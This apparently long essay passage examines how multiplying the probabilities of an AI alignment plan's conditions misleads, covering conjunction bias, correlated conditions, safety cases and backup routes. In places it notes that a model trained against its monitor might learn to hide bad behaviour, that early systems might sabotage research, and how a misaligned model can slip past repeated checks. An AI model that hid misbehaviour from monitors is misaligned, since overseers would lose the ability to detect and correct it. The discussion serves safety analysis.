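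He then separated the volunteers who broke the rule at most twice from those who broke it at least ten times. The true probability averaged about 5% across the twelve sets. The rule-breakers' estimates averaged 34%, and the better group's averaged 7%. Even the better group put the rarest events at five times their true probability or more. Describing the spinners as a lottery with a $100 prize did not help, and neither did telling people that the spins happened one after another. In one group, the questionnaire gave people the three probabilities instead of having them judge spinners, and 16 of the 36 people broke the rule nearly every time.

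The same volunteers judged single spinners fairly accurately, apart from overestimating the smallest black areas, but they couldn't combine the factors in their heads. This is the best experimental case for multiplying on paper. Tversky and Kahneman applied it to planning, arguing that developing a new product requires a series of steps to go right, and that people who judge the series as a whole will be too optimistic about finishing it, or about finishing it on time. A five-condition alignment plan likewise needs every condition to hold.

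Fischhoff cautioned that although splitting a rare event replaces a number people can't picture with several they can, it also creates a conjunction, which people misjudge. The volunteers in his experiments misjudged it because they had to combine the probabilities themselves. A calculator solves that problem but can't correct the individual probabilities, and nobody can directly see the probability of a condition such as "developers adopt the method".

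### How the list moves the numbers

The probability people give to one possibility also depends on which others they are shown. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Its branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw the whole diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems".

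Another group saw a version that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47% but rose only to 14%. The group assigned the rest of the missing probability to the branches it could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) called the general effect unpacking and built a theory around it in *Support Theory*. They asked students what share of deaths in the United States have natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Estimates for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% as a single category to 53% when accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes were estimated separately. Together, the separate estimates for natural and unnatural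 causes came to 126% of all deaths.

About 92% of deaths were in fact natural and about 8% unnatural, so splitting the categories improved the estimate for natural deaths but made the estimate for unnatural deaths much worse.

A list of conditions is also a list of ways to fail, so it can have the same effect. Suppose someone thinks a plan has a 70% chance of working. They then read five specific ways it could fail, find each one worth worrying about, and give each condition a 90% chance of holding. The product is 59%, so their estimate of the chance of failure has risen from 30% to 41%. The list may have reminded them of dangers they had overlooked, in which case 59% is the better number. Or they may have given each danger more probability simply because it was named, and an observer can't tell which happened.

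In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed that effects like these may arise because people begin by giving an equal share to every possibility they are shown, then adjust too little for what they know. Their participants' answers, including those of experts in decision analysis, leaned toward whatever equal split the question suggested. This bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject.

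This may explain Soares's 1 in 2^n. A condition either holds or fails, so an equal split gives each outcome 50%. The less an estimator knows about a condition, the closer their estimate will stay to that starting point. Nobody knows much about how well people will be able to check the research of AI systems that don't exist yet, so the starting point is likely to strongly influence estimates of that condition. Changing the form of the question is also likely to change the answer. If the options are "people catch nearly all serious mistakes", "they catch most of them" and "they miss many", an equal split puts two thirds on the first two. If the plan can work with either of those, the condition starts at two thirds instead of 50%.

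Fischhoff also found that people's answers depended on how he divided a probability among the spinners. He had built each target probability in four ways. A 12.5% chance, for example, could come from three spinners that were each half black, or from spinners that were about 25%, 59% and 84% black. Volunteers who understood the conjunction rule gave answers roughly twice as high for the equal spinners as for the most unequal ones. They seem to have paid more attention to the one small black area than to the large areas next to it. Similarly, people who judge a plan as a whole may rate one with a visibly weak condition below one with several mediocre conditions, even if both have the same chance of working.

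In the experiments on compound bets, people overrate a chain as a whole because they stay close to the probability of one step, and multiplying removes that error. In these experiments, people judge separate items, and their numbers depend on how somebody divided the subject. Multiplying carries that error into the result. Either error would put a direct estimate above the product, so an estimator can't tell from the gap alone whether the product or the direct estimate needs correcting.

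### Does splitting make estimates more accurate?

Most of the evidence that splitting helps comes from estimates of quantities. Most people have no idea how many cigarettes a country smokes in a year, but they can guess its population, the share of people who smoke and the number each smoker gets through in a day. MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1991) studied aids of this kind in *Problem Structuring Aids for Quantitative Estimation*, and research in that tradition has generally found that splitting helps most when a direct guess would be very uncertain. Even for quantities, though, splitting doesn't reliably help. In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) had people give probability distributions for unknown quantities, and splitting the problem improved neither their accuracy nor how well their stated confidence matched the results.

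Splitting a probability may help less than splitting a quantity, because errors in the parts of a quantity often cancel. Someone who guesses twice the right number of smokers and half the right number of cigarettes per smoker still gets the right total. But an estimate of a condition whose true probability is 0.95 can be at most five percentage points too high, while it can be up to ninety-five too low. If most of the conditions on a list are likely, the larger errors will nearly all lower the product, with little to offset them.

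Some forecasting questions mix the two kinds of problem. One prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) instructs a language model to split a question into "independent (or semi-independent)" factual parts that together determine the answer. Its example is whether a company will go bankrupt, which depends on factors such as its revenue and the state of the market. A forecaster can look up a company's revenue, but there is no such figure for a condition like "the early systems work honestly."

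One advantage of testing AI forecasters is that researchers can ask the same model hundreds of questions in different ways and compare the results. They normally use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

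In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions about events that the models couldn't have seen in training. Compared with a plain request for a probability, asking the models to break the event into parts worsened the score by 0.007, and asking for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from simpler guesses, worsened it by 0.008. Splitting the question by time improved it by 0.008. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance.

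Prompting the models to reason by Bayes' theorem made their scores worse by 0.030, which is too large to be chance. Their average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so a loss of 0.030 is most or all of their lead over someone who always answers 50%.

In a second round, the researchers tried a prompt written by experienced human forecasters. The prompt tells the model to state its odds, think of two or three related statements, and give new odds supposing each is true. Of everything they tested, this is the closest to the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires. The prompt made the score worse by 0.023, the only significant change in that round.

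Shading doesn't explain why the splitting prompts failed. The models' answers were on average 13 points away from 50% with the plain request, about 17 with the prompt to split the event, and 20 with the Bayesian prompt. The answers became more extreme without becoming more accurate, which suggests that the models were rearranging information they already had.

Bosse and colleagues found that forecasts improved when splitting a question brought in new information. For 500 of their questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions that it expected to be informative about the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion, and Gemini 3 Pro then read everything and answered the main question. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the subquestions. The score with subquestions was better in 94% of 10,000 resamples of the data.

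The Brier score measures both calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match the frequency of events, and how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The whole gain was in calibration, where the error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating the two kinds of events. Calibration matters more for someone who plans to multiply the probabilities, because the product depends on the size of each one.

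Part of the improvement may have come from the additional research done for the subquestions, rather than from splitting the question. Most of that research was done two days after the original research, and the same effort spent on the main question might have helped too. The final forecast was also a judgment by a model that had read the subquestions, not a product of their probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a list to decide what to look into, but much weaker evidence for using a list as a formula.

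### Checking the numbers

A few quick checks can show an estimator where these errors are. Trying to be careful won't remove them, since caution causes one of them.

One way to check a probability is to restate it as a failure rate. A probability of 0.95 means one failure in twenty and 0.85 means three in twenty, so the second implies three times as many failures. An estimator who has written 0.85 for "developers adopt the method" can imagine twenty situations as favorable as this one and ask whether the developers would refuse in three of them. If one refusal seems more plausible, the number should be 0.95.

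Schoenegger and colleagues found some support for thinking in frequencies. A prompt that asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur was among the best they tried, though its advantage was significant only in the simpler of their two analyses, not in the main one. The benefit comes from having to picture the failures. Odds can bring back the original problem, since Tversky and Kahneman's second group gave odds and their estimates were still too moderate.

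A second check is to state each condition both ways. The estimator gives a probability that people can catch the early systems' mistakes and, preferably on another day, a probability that a serious mistake gets past them. The two should add up to 100%. If they are 85% and 25%, the estimator's probability for the condition is between 75% and 85%. If all five conditions have this range, the product is between 0.24 and 0.44, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting only one end of it.

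If the second question only adds the word "not", most people will subtract their first answer from 100 and learn nothing. Naming particular failures, such as a subtle error in a proof or a result that the system has slanted, makes people think again. According to Tversky and Koehler's findings, it will also make failure seem more likely. It is best to treat the two answers as bounds and not use either to correct the other.

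The third check is to redo the estimate with fewer conditions. Four of the five conditions in the example plan concern whether the research produces a method that works in time, and the fifth is whether developers adopt it. At 0.8 each, the first four multiply to 0.41. The estimator can then judge directly, without the list, how likely the research is to succeed. If the answer is 0.6, the two estimates disagree, because four equal probabilities would each have to be about 0.88, not 0.8, to multiply to 0.6.

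The estimator then has to decide which number to defend. If 0.88 seems right for each condition, the 0.8s were too low. If 0.88 seems far too high for "the method still works on stronger systems", the 0.6 was too high, an error of optimism like that of Bar-Hillel's bettors. Soares suggests that the numbers are good enough when the later probabilities, given the earlier conditions, are so close to certainty that a critic couldn't lower the total by splitting the list further. If dividing "the research succeeds" into eight conditions would give a much lower answer than dividing it into four, at least one of the two sets of numbers is wrong.

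## Conditions that tend to hold or fail together

The example plan's score of 0.33 comes from multiplying five probabilities of 0.8, which assumes that the five conditions are independent. If they aren't, the score can be far from the plan's true probability of success, even if each 0.8 is correct.

Suppose a jar holds jelly beans that are all one color, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The probability of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3, because the first blue bean shows that the whole jar is blue, so every later factor in the chain rule is 1. Before anyone draws, each bean has a 1/3 chance of being blue, but multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which would be correct only if the draws were independent. They are dependent, even though no bean affects any other, because they all depend on the color of the jar.

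### One cause behind five conditions

The difficulty of alignment could play the same role for an alignment plan. If alignment is easy, early systems probably work honestly, people can spot their mistakes, the research finishes sooner, the method carries over to stronger systems, and it is practical for developers to adopt it. If alignment is hard, all five conditions are in doubt.

Suppose alignment is easy with probability 0.7 and hard with probability 0.3. If it is easy, each of five conditions holds independently with probability 0.95, and if it is hard, each holds independently with probability 0.45. Each condition alone then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80, so someone who considers them one at a time and multiplies will get 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. But the probability that all five hold is 0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.55.

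The chain rule gives the same answer. Each condition that holds is evidence that alignment is easy, which raises the probability of the next one.

| Condition | Chance that alignment is easy, given the earlier conditions | Conditional probability | Running product | Running product if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The early systems work honestly | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| People can catch the systems' mistakes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
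| There is time before stronger systems arrive | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| The method still works on stronger systems | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Developers adopt the method | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

On average, one of the five conditions fails, with or without the common cause. The common cause bunches the failures together, so that an average of 0.25 conditions fail if alignment is easy and 2.75 if it is hard. A plan that needs all five fails whether one condition fails or four do, so bunching leaves more cases in which none fail. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains its own measurements this way, and adds that bunching is harmful when the parts of a system are meant to back each other up.

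Nearly all of the 0.55 comes from the cases where alignment is easy, so the estimate depends mostly on the 0.7. If that number were 0.5, each condition alone would have a probability of 0.70, and the plan would have a 0.40 chance of success. A commenter on the forum post where Carlsmith first shared his report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, recommended working on the common cause directly. The commenter wrote that when people are competently trying to achieve something, most of the uncertainty is about how hard and how effectively they are trying, and that this affects every step.

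Estimators rarely raise their later numbers as far as the table requires. The common cause isn't listed on any line, so a person who reads "developers adopt the method" thinks about developers rather than what four earlier successes would imply about alignment. The required change also looks like overconfidence. Going from 0.80 to 0.94 cuts the chance of failure from one in five to about one in sixteen, and people who have learned to distrust numbers above 0.9 will hesitate. Yudkowsky also warns that supposing something has happened changes people's minds less than seeing it happen. An estimator who makes half of each adjustment writes 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87, and gets a product a little over 0.42.

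### Limits under any dependence

The probability that all the conditions hold has an upper and a lower limit, however the conditions are related. It can't exceed the probability of the least likely condition. It also can't be less than 1 minus the sum of the conditions' separate chances of failing, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed that sum. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a short proof.

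| Probability of each of five conditions | Floor | Product if independent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When each condition is very likely, the product of their probabilities is close to the lowest possible chance that all of them hold, given those probabilities. Multiplying as if the conditions were independent can therefore give an estimate that is much too low, but only slightly too high.

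With five conditions at 0.8 each, the limits are too far apart to help. The floor of 0 is possible if exactly one condition always fails and each is equally likely to be the one. Singh (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a paper on systems built from several AI agents, points out that the floor is often zero and therefore useless. It is zero whenever the average probability of m conditions is at or below 1 − 1/m, so ten conditions must average more than 0.9 before it is informative.

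Singh's remedy is to measure how the parts perform when they run together and compute a tighter lower bound from that. An estimator can approximate this by asking how often two conditions would fail together. In the easy-or-hard example, each condition fails 20% of the time, and any two both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.55², or 9.25%. The first condition therefore contributes 20 points to the chance that something fails, and each later one adds at most 10.75, because 9.25 points of its failures overlap with failures of the condition before it. The chance that something fails is then at most 63%, so the plan has at least a 37% chance of success. Its chance is also at most 69%, because all five conditions can't hold more often than two of them do. Knowing how the conditions behave in pairs thus narrows the range from 0–80% to 37–69%, which excludes the 33% from multiplying.

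Singh also proves that fitting a model of the dependence and trusting its margin of error can be worse than making no assumption. More data shrinks the margin of error but may still not determine which model is right. The easy-or-hard story has the same weakness. If alignment instead has a 0.8 chance of being easy, and all the conditions hold when it is easy and fail when it is not, each condition still has a probability of 0.8, but the plan's chance of success is also 0.8.

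### The sum of doubts in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Some safety engineers use Aksu's floor to judge how confident to be in such an argument. They call it the sum of doubts, where a doubt is 1 minus a probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this floor with the product on one part of an argument about cyberattacks.

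That part claims that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must update the safety case within five, and the system must go offline within one more day. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assigned these claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and assigned four more to the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. The product of all seven was 0.20. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the floor was 0.

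Barrett and colleagues also asked how confident a developer would have to be in each of the seven components to reach 95% overall, if equally confident in all of them. Adding the doubts gives 99.29%, and multiplying the probabilities gives 99.27%. They expect that level of confidence to be extremely difficult to reach for claims about cyberattacks, and the full safety case has many more components.

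The two methods agree closely at this level, but dependence still matters because neither accounts for the ways it can help. If seven components always held or failed together, each would need a probability of only 95% for all seven to hold with 95% probability. The confidence a developer needs in each component is therefore between 95% and 99.3%, depending on how closely the components are linked. Barrett and colleagues give reasons to think that theirs are linked. The same budget, team and research may support monitoring, updating and shutting down, and a fast update leaves more time for the shutdown. The paper lists independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplying the probabilities requires it. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a valid lower bound in every case, and the exact probability when no two components can fail together.

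They also noticed that a more thorough safety case gets a lower score, since each added claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, suggest raising the result by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues worry that such adjustments are subjective, and mention Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with conditional probabilities attached, as a more flexible alternative. The easy-or-hard calculation is a very small Bayesian network.

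### Multi-step AI agents

Researchers can run an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, thousands of times to see which steps fail together, which nobody can do with an alignment plan. People usually estimate an agent's chance of success by multiplying the success rates of its steps, just as a product score multiplies the probabilities of a plan's conditions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. The paper treats this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and because dependence between steps can make the true figure much higher or lower.

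Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, worked out how far. For two steps or conditions A and B, the formula is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + ρ × √[P(A)(1 − P(A))] × √[P(B)(1 − P(B))]

Here ρ is the correlation between A and B, which is 0 if they are independent, positive if they tend to hold together and negative if one tends to hold when the other fails. If A and B each have probability 0.8, the formula becomes 0.64 + 0.16ρ. In the easy-or-hard example, ρ is about 0.33, which gives 0.69, as in the table.

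For longer lists, a condition's probability given that all the earlier conditions hold differs from its unconditional probability p by ρ × √[p(1 − p)] × √[(1 − R)/R]. Here R is the probability that all the earlier conditions hold, and ρ is now the correlation between this condition and all the earlier ones holding. The last factor grows as R falls, so the same correlation can matter more near the bottom of a list than near the top. With p at 0.8 and ρ at 0.33, the difference is about 7 points when R is 0.8 and about 11 points when R is 0.58.

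Lin and colleagues also measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Steps tended to succeed or fail together for both models they tested, and multiplying the separate success rates underestimated the chance of success for every run longer than a few steps. The evidence from chains of questions was much weaker, with errors positively correlated in just one of four setups, and only barely. Lin and colleagues suggest that the link is stronger in the game because later steps directly use the results of earlier ones.

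*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents work through long sequences of dependent software requests, found a much larger gap. Each segment can be run alone or as part of a chain. For chains of two segments, the product of the separate pass rates almost exactly matched the actual pass rate of 84%. For chains of twenty, the product was 41.4%, but agents passed 74.4%. One model, GPT-5.5, passed 94.9% of segments run alone, which implies a pass rate of about 35% for chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7% of them.

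Part of that gap may come from the grading. A chain passes if the final answer and the earlier results that matter for it are right, so a model can make some mistakes along the way and still pass. The paper suggests that the rest is real correlation, since a model that does well on the early part of a simulated setting tends to do well on the later parts. A product score can likewise be too low because some conditions are unneeded or because the conditions are correlated.

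Papers on agents disagree about the direction of the error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that when errors are positively correlated, long tasks fail more often than the product predicts. Its derivation correctly starts from the fact that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run. But more variation can mean more runs with no errors as well as more with many. In the two-step case, the formula above shows that a positive ρ always raises the chance that both steps succeed.

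The agent results show that the effect can be large, but they don't measure how large it is for an alignment plan. The same model takes every step in an agent's task, so the model's ability affects all the steps. An alignment plan's conditions concern different things, such as how AI systems behave and how companies spend money.

### Trusting whoever has been right so far

Soares explained the correlation in AI arguments similarly. He wrote that if a future matches one or two surprising entries on a list, some underlying force is probably driving all the entries, so the probabilities of the later ones should rise sharply.

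*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong essay, argues that critics of multiplying worry too much about alternative routes and too little about correlation. Its author is 75% confident that its claims are largely correct. According to the essay, people judge apparently separate conditions using the same few rules of thumb. For instance, someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas of life will think both that alignment is hard and that a misaligned AI could take over quickly. When people imagine that one condition has turned out differently than they expected, they change their belief about that condition but not the rule of thumb behind it.

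As evidence, the essay uses the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to its six conditions. For thirteen of the fifteen pairs of conditions, reviewers who gave a higher probability to one tended to give a higher probability to the other. If the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of two or fewer negative correlations would be 0.4%.

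The author advises giving this result almost no weight, and that advice is right. The fifteen correlations aren't independent, because they come from the same few people and the same six columns of numbers. The author also left out one reviewer. Soares had answered a list of three conditions, so the author split his last two answers evenly across five of the six, which makes him look uniformly pessimistic. One such reviewer can raise many of the correlations. In a footnote, the author asks whether the essay would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

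Correlated answers show that some people are more pessimistic than others across the board, but they don't show that the conditions themselves are linked. The essay's best argument addresses this gap. Suppose an estimator trusts two forecasters equally. One gives each of six conditions a 0.9 chance, the other gives each 0.3, and both treat the conditions as independent. Averaging their forecasts gives 0.6 for each condition, and multiplying the six averages gives about 5%. But if the first condition holds, the estimator should trust the more confident forecaster three times as much as the other, and if the second also holds, nine times as much. The conditional probabilities rise from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.84 and keep rising, so the chance that all six hold is about 27%.

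The author compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each time in a different stock. The trader should hesitate to do it again on Thursday, even if there was a separate reason for each bet. The losses show that the market was right three times, but not what other traders knew. The author thinks people adjust too little because they can learn to defer to someone who keeps being right, but can't start thinking like that person without knowing the reasoning.

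The argument is strongest when the list comes from someone who predicted all of it, as Trump's supporters did in 2015. It applies only partly to alignment plans. If Google's first four conditions held, an estimator should trust Google's judgment more on the rest. But correctly predicting how fast AI will improve over the next few years is only modest evidence that Google is right about whether a method will work on systems far stronger than today's.

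The essay also cites a mathematical result about logical inductors, idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to statements they can't yet prove. Suppose a fairly simple procedure generates an endless list of statements that don't contradict the reasoner's starting assumptions. As the list grows, the reasoner comes to trust whatever is producing it, and the probability it gives to the next statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true, approaches 1. This happens even if no statement on the list logically implies any other.

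The theorem concerns the limit of an infinite list, so it doesn't show how much to adjust after five conditions. For short lists, the rule behind Silver's revised estimate of Trump's chances gives a rough idea of the size. After k successes in a row, it puts the chance of another at (k + 1)/(k + 2). Six stages then get 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, which multiply to 1/7, or 14%, instead of the 1.6% that results from giving each stage 1/2. Once four stages are over, the chance of surviving the last two is 71%, and the prediction markets were at about 75% when Trump reached that point. The match is partly luck, since the rule uses no details about Trump or the stages, but its adjustments are far larger than the ones Silver made.

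### Conditions that are unrelated in fact

Carlsmith had partly answered this argument in 2021, in his replies to Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He accepted that futures where many of the listed conditions have held probably share some underlying cause, and suggested candidates such as a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities or a generally incompetent response from society. He was also considering raising one of his later probabilities, because misaligned AI is more likely to disempower people altogether in a world where it does a trillion dollars of damage.

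But he thought that how easy alignment is has little to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well society handles it. He called these "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense". The best candidate he could find for a link was that perhaps Yudkowsky "is right about stuff" in general, so that if one of Yudkowsky's predictions came true, that would be evidence for the others.

Conditions in an estimate can therefore be dependent for two reasons. They may share a cause in the world, as the jelly beans do, or the same person may have predicted them all, so that one correct prediction is evidence about that person's judgment. Both affect the probability, because a probability describes what the estimator should believe. The second kind of dependence is usually weaker, since people can be right about one subject and wrong about another.

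Carlsmith's point limits how far the easy-or-hard story applies. Suppose it covers only three of the example plan's conditions: the early systems work honestly, people can catch their mistakes, and the method works on stronger systems. Suppose also that time and adoption each have probability 0.8, independent of everything else. The three linked conditions all hold with probability 0.63, so all five hold with probability 0.63 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.40. That is closer to the 0.33 from full independence than to the 0.55 from applying the story to all five conditions.

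Whether a condition belongs in the linked group also depends on its wording. "Systems much stronger than today's arrive after 2035" is only about timing and may well be unrelated to how hard alignment is. The plan, however, requires the research to finish before those systems arrive. Harder research takes longer, so this condition is linked to the difficulty of alignment even if the arrival date is not. Replacing the second wording with the first would leave out a dependence that the plan still has.

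### When the product is too high

Dependence can also make a product too high, as it does for the chance of drawing two aces. In an extreme case from Lin and colleagues, one step succeeds if a coin lands heads and the next succeeds if the same coin lands tails. The product of their success rates is 1/4, but the chance that both succeed is 0.

In alignment, the usual reason for this is that a plan has two requirements that conflict. The example plan needs early systems that are strong enough to do useful research and weak enough for people to supervise. Suppose the list has a separate entry for each requirement, and the early systems' strength is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. Systems above 4 are useful, and people can supervise systems below 6. Each entry then has a probability of 0.6, and the product is 0.36. But only systems between 4 and 6 meet both requirements, so the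 real chance is 0.20, the lowest possible value for two conditions that each have a probability of 0.6. If systems had to be above 6 to be useful, the chance would be 0, no matter how carefully the estimator had judged each entry.

Dickens's list avoids this problem by putting both demands in a single condition, that an AI useful enough to solve alignment is not an existential threat. Anyone who writes the condition this way has to consider how the two demands overlap.

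Competition between two likely conditions does much less damage. Suppose developers will end up with either a thorough, expensive method or a cheap, weaker one, with equal probability. The thorough method has a 0.95 chance of working and a 0.65 chance of being adopted, while the cheap one has a 0.65 chance of working and a 0.95 chance of being adopted. Each condition has an average probability of 0.8, so multiplying them gives 0.64. The true chance that both hold is 0.62. For any two conditions at 0.8, that chance is at least 0.60 however strongly they conflict, and it rises to 0.80 if they always hold or fail together.

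The error grows with the number of conditions, and checking them in pairs may not reveal it. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* constructs a case in which every two steps of a task are positively correlated, but the whole task fails 96% of the time, compared with 87.5% if the steps were independent. So even if every pair of conditions tends to hold together, the product of their probabilities may not be too low. It is safer to conclude that the product is too low when an identifiable common cause, such as alignment being easy, would make all the conditions more likely at once.

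## Ways to succeed when a condition fails

Even when it allows for dependence, a product score is only the probability that every condition on the list holds. Strong AI systems could still turn out aligned if one of the conditions failed. So if success is certain when all the conditions hold, the product is a lower bound on the chance of success. The full calculation, which an earlier example applied to Soares's survival list, is:

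P(success) = P(all hold) + P(success given not all hold) × P(not all hold)

In the easy-or-hard example, all five conditions hold with probability 0.55. If success still happens one time in five when at least one condition fails, the total chance of success is 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.64. If the conditions were independent, they would all hold with probability 0.33, and the same one-in-five chance would bring the total to 0.46.

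The product is a lower bound on the plan's chance of success only if the list of conditions is complete. Dickens, for instance, said he had left many conditions off his list for Google's plan. Suppose the five-condition plan also needs some unlisted things with a combined 0.84 chance of going right. Including them cancels the gain from the alternative routes and brings the estimate back to 0.55.

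### Judging the chance of recovery

"Something on the list fails" covers 31 combinations of failures, so the one-in-five figure is hard to judge directly. The cases where exactly one condition fails are an easier place to start. The chances below are invented to show the method.

| The only condition that fails | How things could still work out | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The early systems work honestly | People catch the sabotage and retrain the systems | 0.5 |
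| People can catch the systems' mistakes | The systems make few mistakes that matter | 0.8 |
| There is time before stronger systems arrive | Developers agree to wait | 0.4 |
| The method still works on stronger systems | Tests reveal this early enough to find another method | 0.4 |
| Developers adopt the method | Governments require them to | 0.4 |

The average chance of recovering from a single failure is 0.5. In the easy-or-hard example, exactly one condition fails 18% of the time, and each of the five is equally likely to be that one, so recovery from single failures adds about 9 points to the chance of success. If nobody ever recovers from two or more failures, the total chance of success is 0.64. At least one condition fails about 45% of the time, and the plan still succeeds in about one in five of those cases.

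With independent conditions, exactly one fails 41% of the time, so using the same table adds 20 points and gives a 0.53 chance of success. The common cause raises the product by 22 points, from 0.33 to 0.55, but raises the chance of success by only 10, because it makes failures occur together, and several failures at once are harder to recover from. An estimator who combines the recovery rate for independent conditions (about 30%) with the product of 0.55 will get 0.69, which is too high.

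The recovery rate should also reflect the evidence a failure gives about how hard alignment is. In the example, learning that at least one condition has failed raises the chance that alignment is hard from 30% to 65%. Someone who imagines a backup working in an average world will overrate it, because people need the backup mostly in worlds where alignment is hard.

### Plans with several branches

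Dickens wants planners to build alternative routes into their plans from the start. He calls a plan like Google's "depth-first" because it follows a single path. In a "breadth-first" plan, developers take one action that depends on condition A, a second that works without A but needs B, and a third that works without either but needs C. Such a plan survives the failure of any two conditions. If A, B and C are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, a plan that needs all three succeeds 12.5% of the time, and a plan that needs only one succeeds 87.5% of the time.

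He would also like breadth within each part of a plan, but thinks the branches closest to the root matter most. The five-condition example supports this view. A backup for the whole plan could help in any of the 45% of cases where something fails, so one that worked in 30% of those cases would add 13.5 points to the plan's chance of success. A backup for a single condition helps only when that condition is the only one to fail, which happens about 3.5% of the time for each, so even a perfect one would add only about 3.5 points.

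Dickens cites Google's two lines of defense as an example of a plan with a little breadth. Suppose training produces an aligned model with probability 0.7, and monitoring and access limits prevent severe harm in 60% of the cases where training fails. The chance of avoiding severe harm is then 0.88. The chance of having an aligned model that will help align its successor is still 0.7, because restricting a misaligned model doesn't make it helpful. An alternative route may therefore raise the chance of achieving one goal but not another.

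The second line of defense is most useful if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first, and parts of Google's plan are designed with this in mind. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may not want to train a model against its own monitor, since the model might learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it. For misuse, they recommend keeping the people who attack the safeguards separate from the people who build them, to avoid shared blind spots. But they also expect the same supporting tools, such as methods for reading a model's internal workings, to strengthen both lines. If those tools were misleading, both lines would be weaker.

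*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog that gives its author's own opinions, applies the idea to detecting misalignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. In this approach, developers train a model and check it for misalignment with many different methods at once. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release and repeat the process if they find a serious sign.

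The author expects that about half a dozen largely independent checks, none of which needs to be reliable on its own, could together catch any dangerous misalignment in early systems that are roughly as capable as human experts. The hypothesis is that the loop ends after a fairly small number of attempts and that the resulting model is very likely aligned.

Repeating the loop weakens the checks, as the essay acknowledges, because each new attempt is another chance for a misaligned model to pass. Suppose each of six independent checks catches a misaligned model half the time and never flags an aligned one. A misaligned model then passes all six one time in 64. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, the model that finally passes is misaligned about 1.5% of the time. If nine in ten attempts do, the figure is 12%, or 53% with only three checks. How far a passing model can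 be trusted therefore depends on how common misalignment was to begin with, which the essay gives as one reason numerical estimates are so uncertain.

Extra checks also help with only one part of the plan. Ordinary training methods must be able to produce an aligned model at all, and developers must have enough time to keep trying despite competition. If each of those conditions has a 0.8 chance of holding and the checks work 98% of the time, the product is 0.63, and adding more checks cannot raise it above 0.64. The author expects both detection and alignment to get harder once systems reason much better than people, and hopes that early systems will by then be doing much of the safety research.

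### Backups that fail together

The 87.5% figure for three backups assumes that they fail independently. If anything that defeats one also defeats the other two, the chance that at least one works is 50%, the same as for a single backup.

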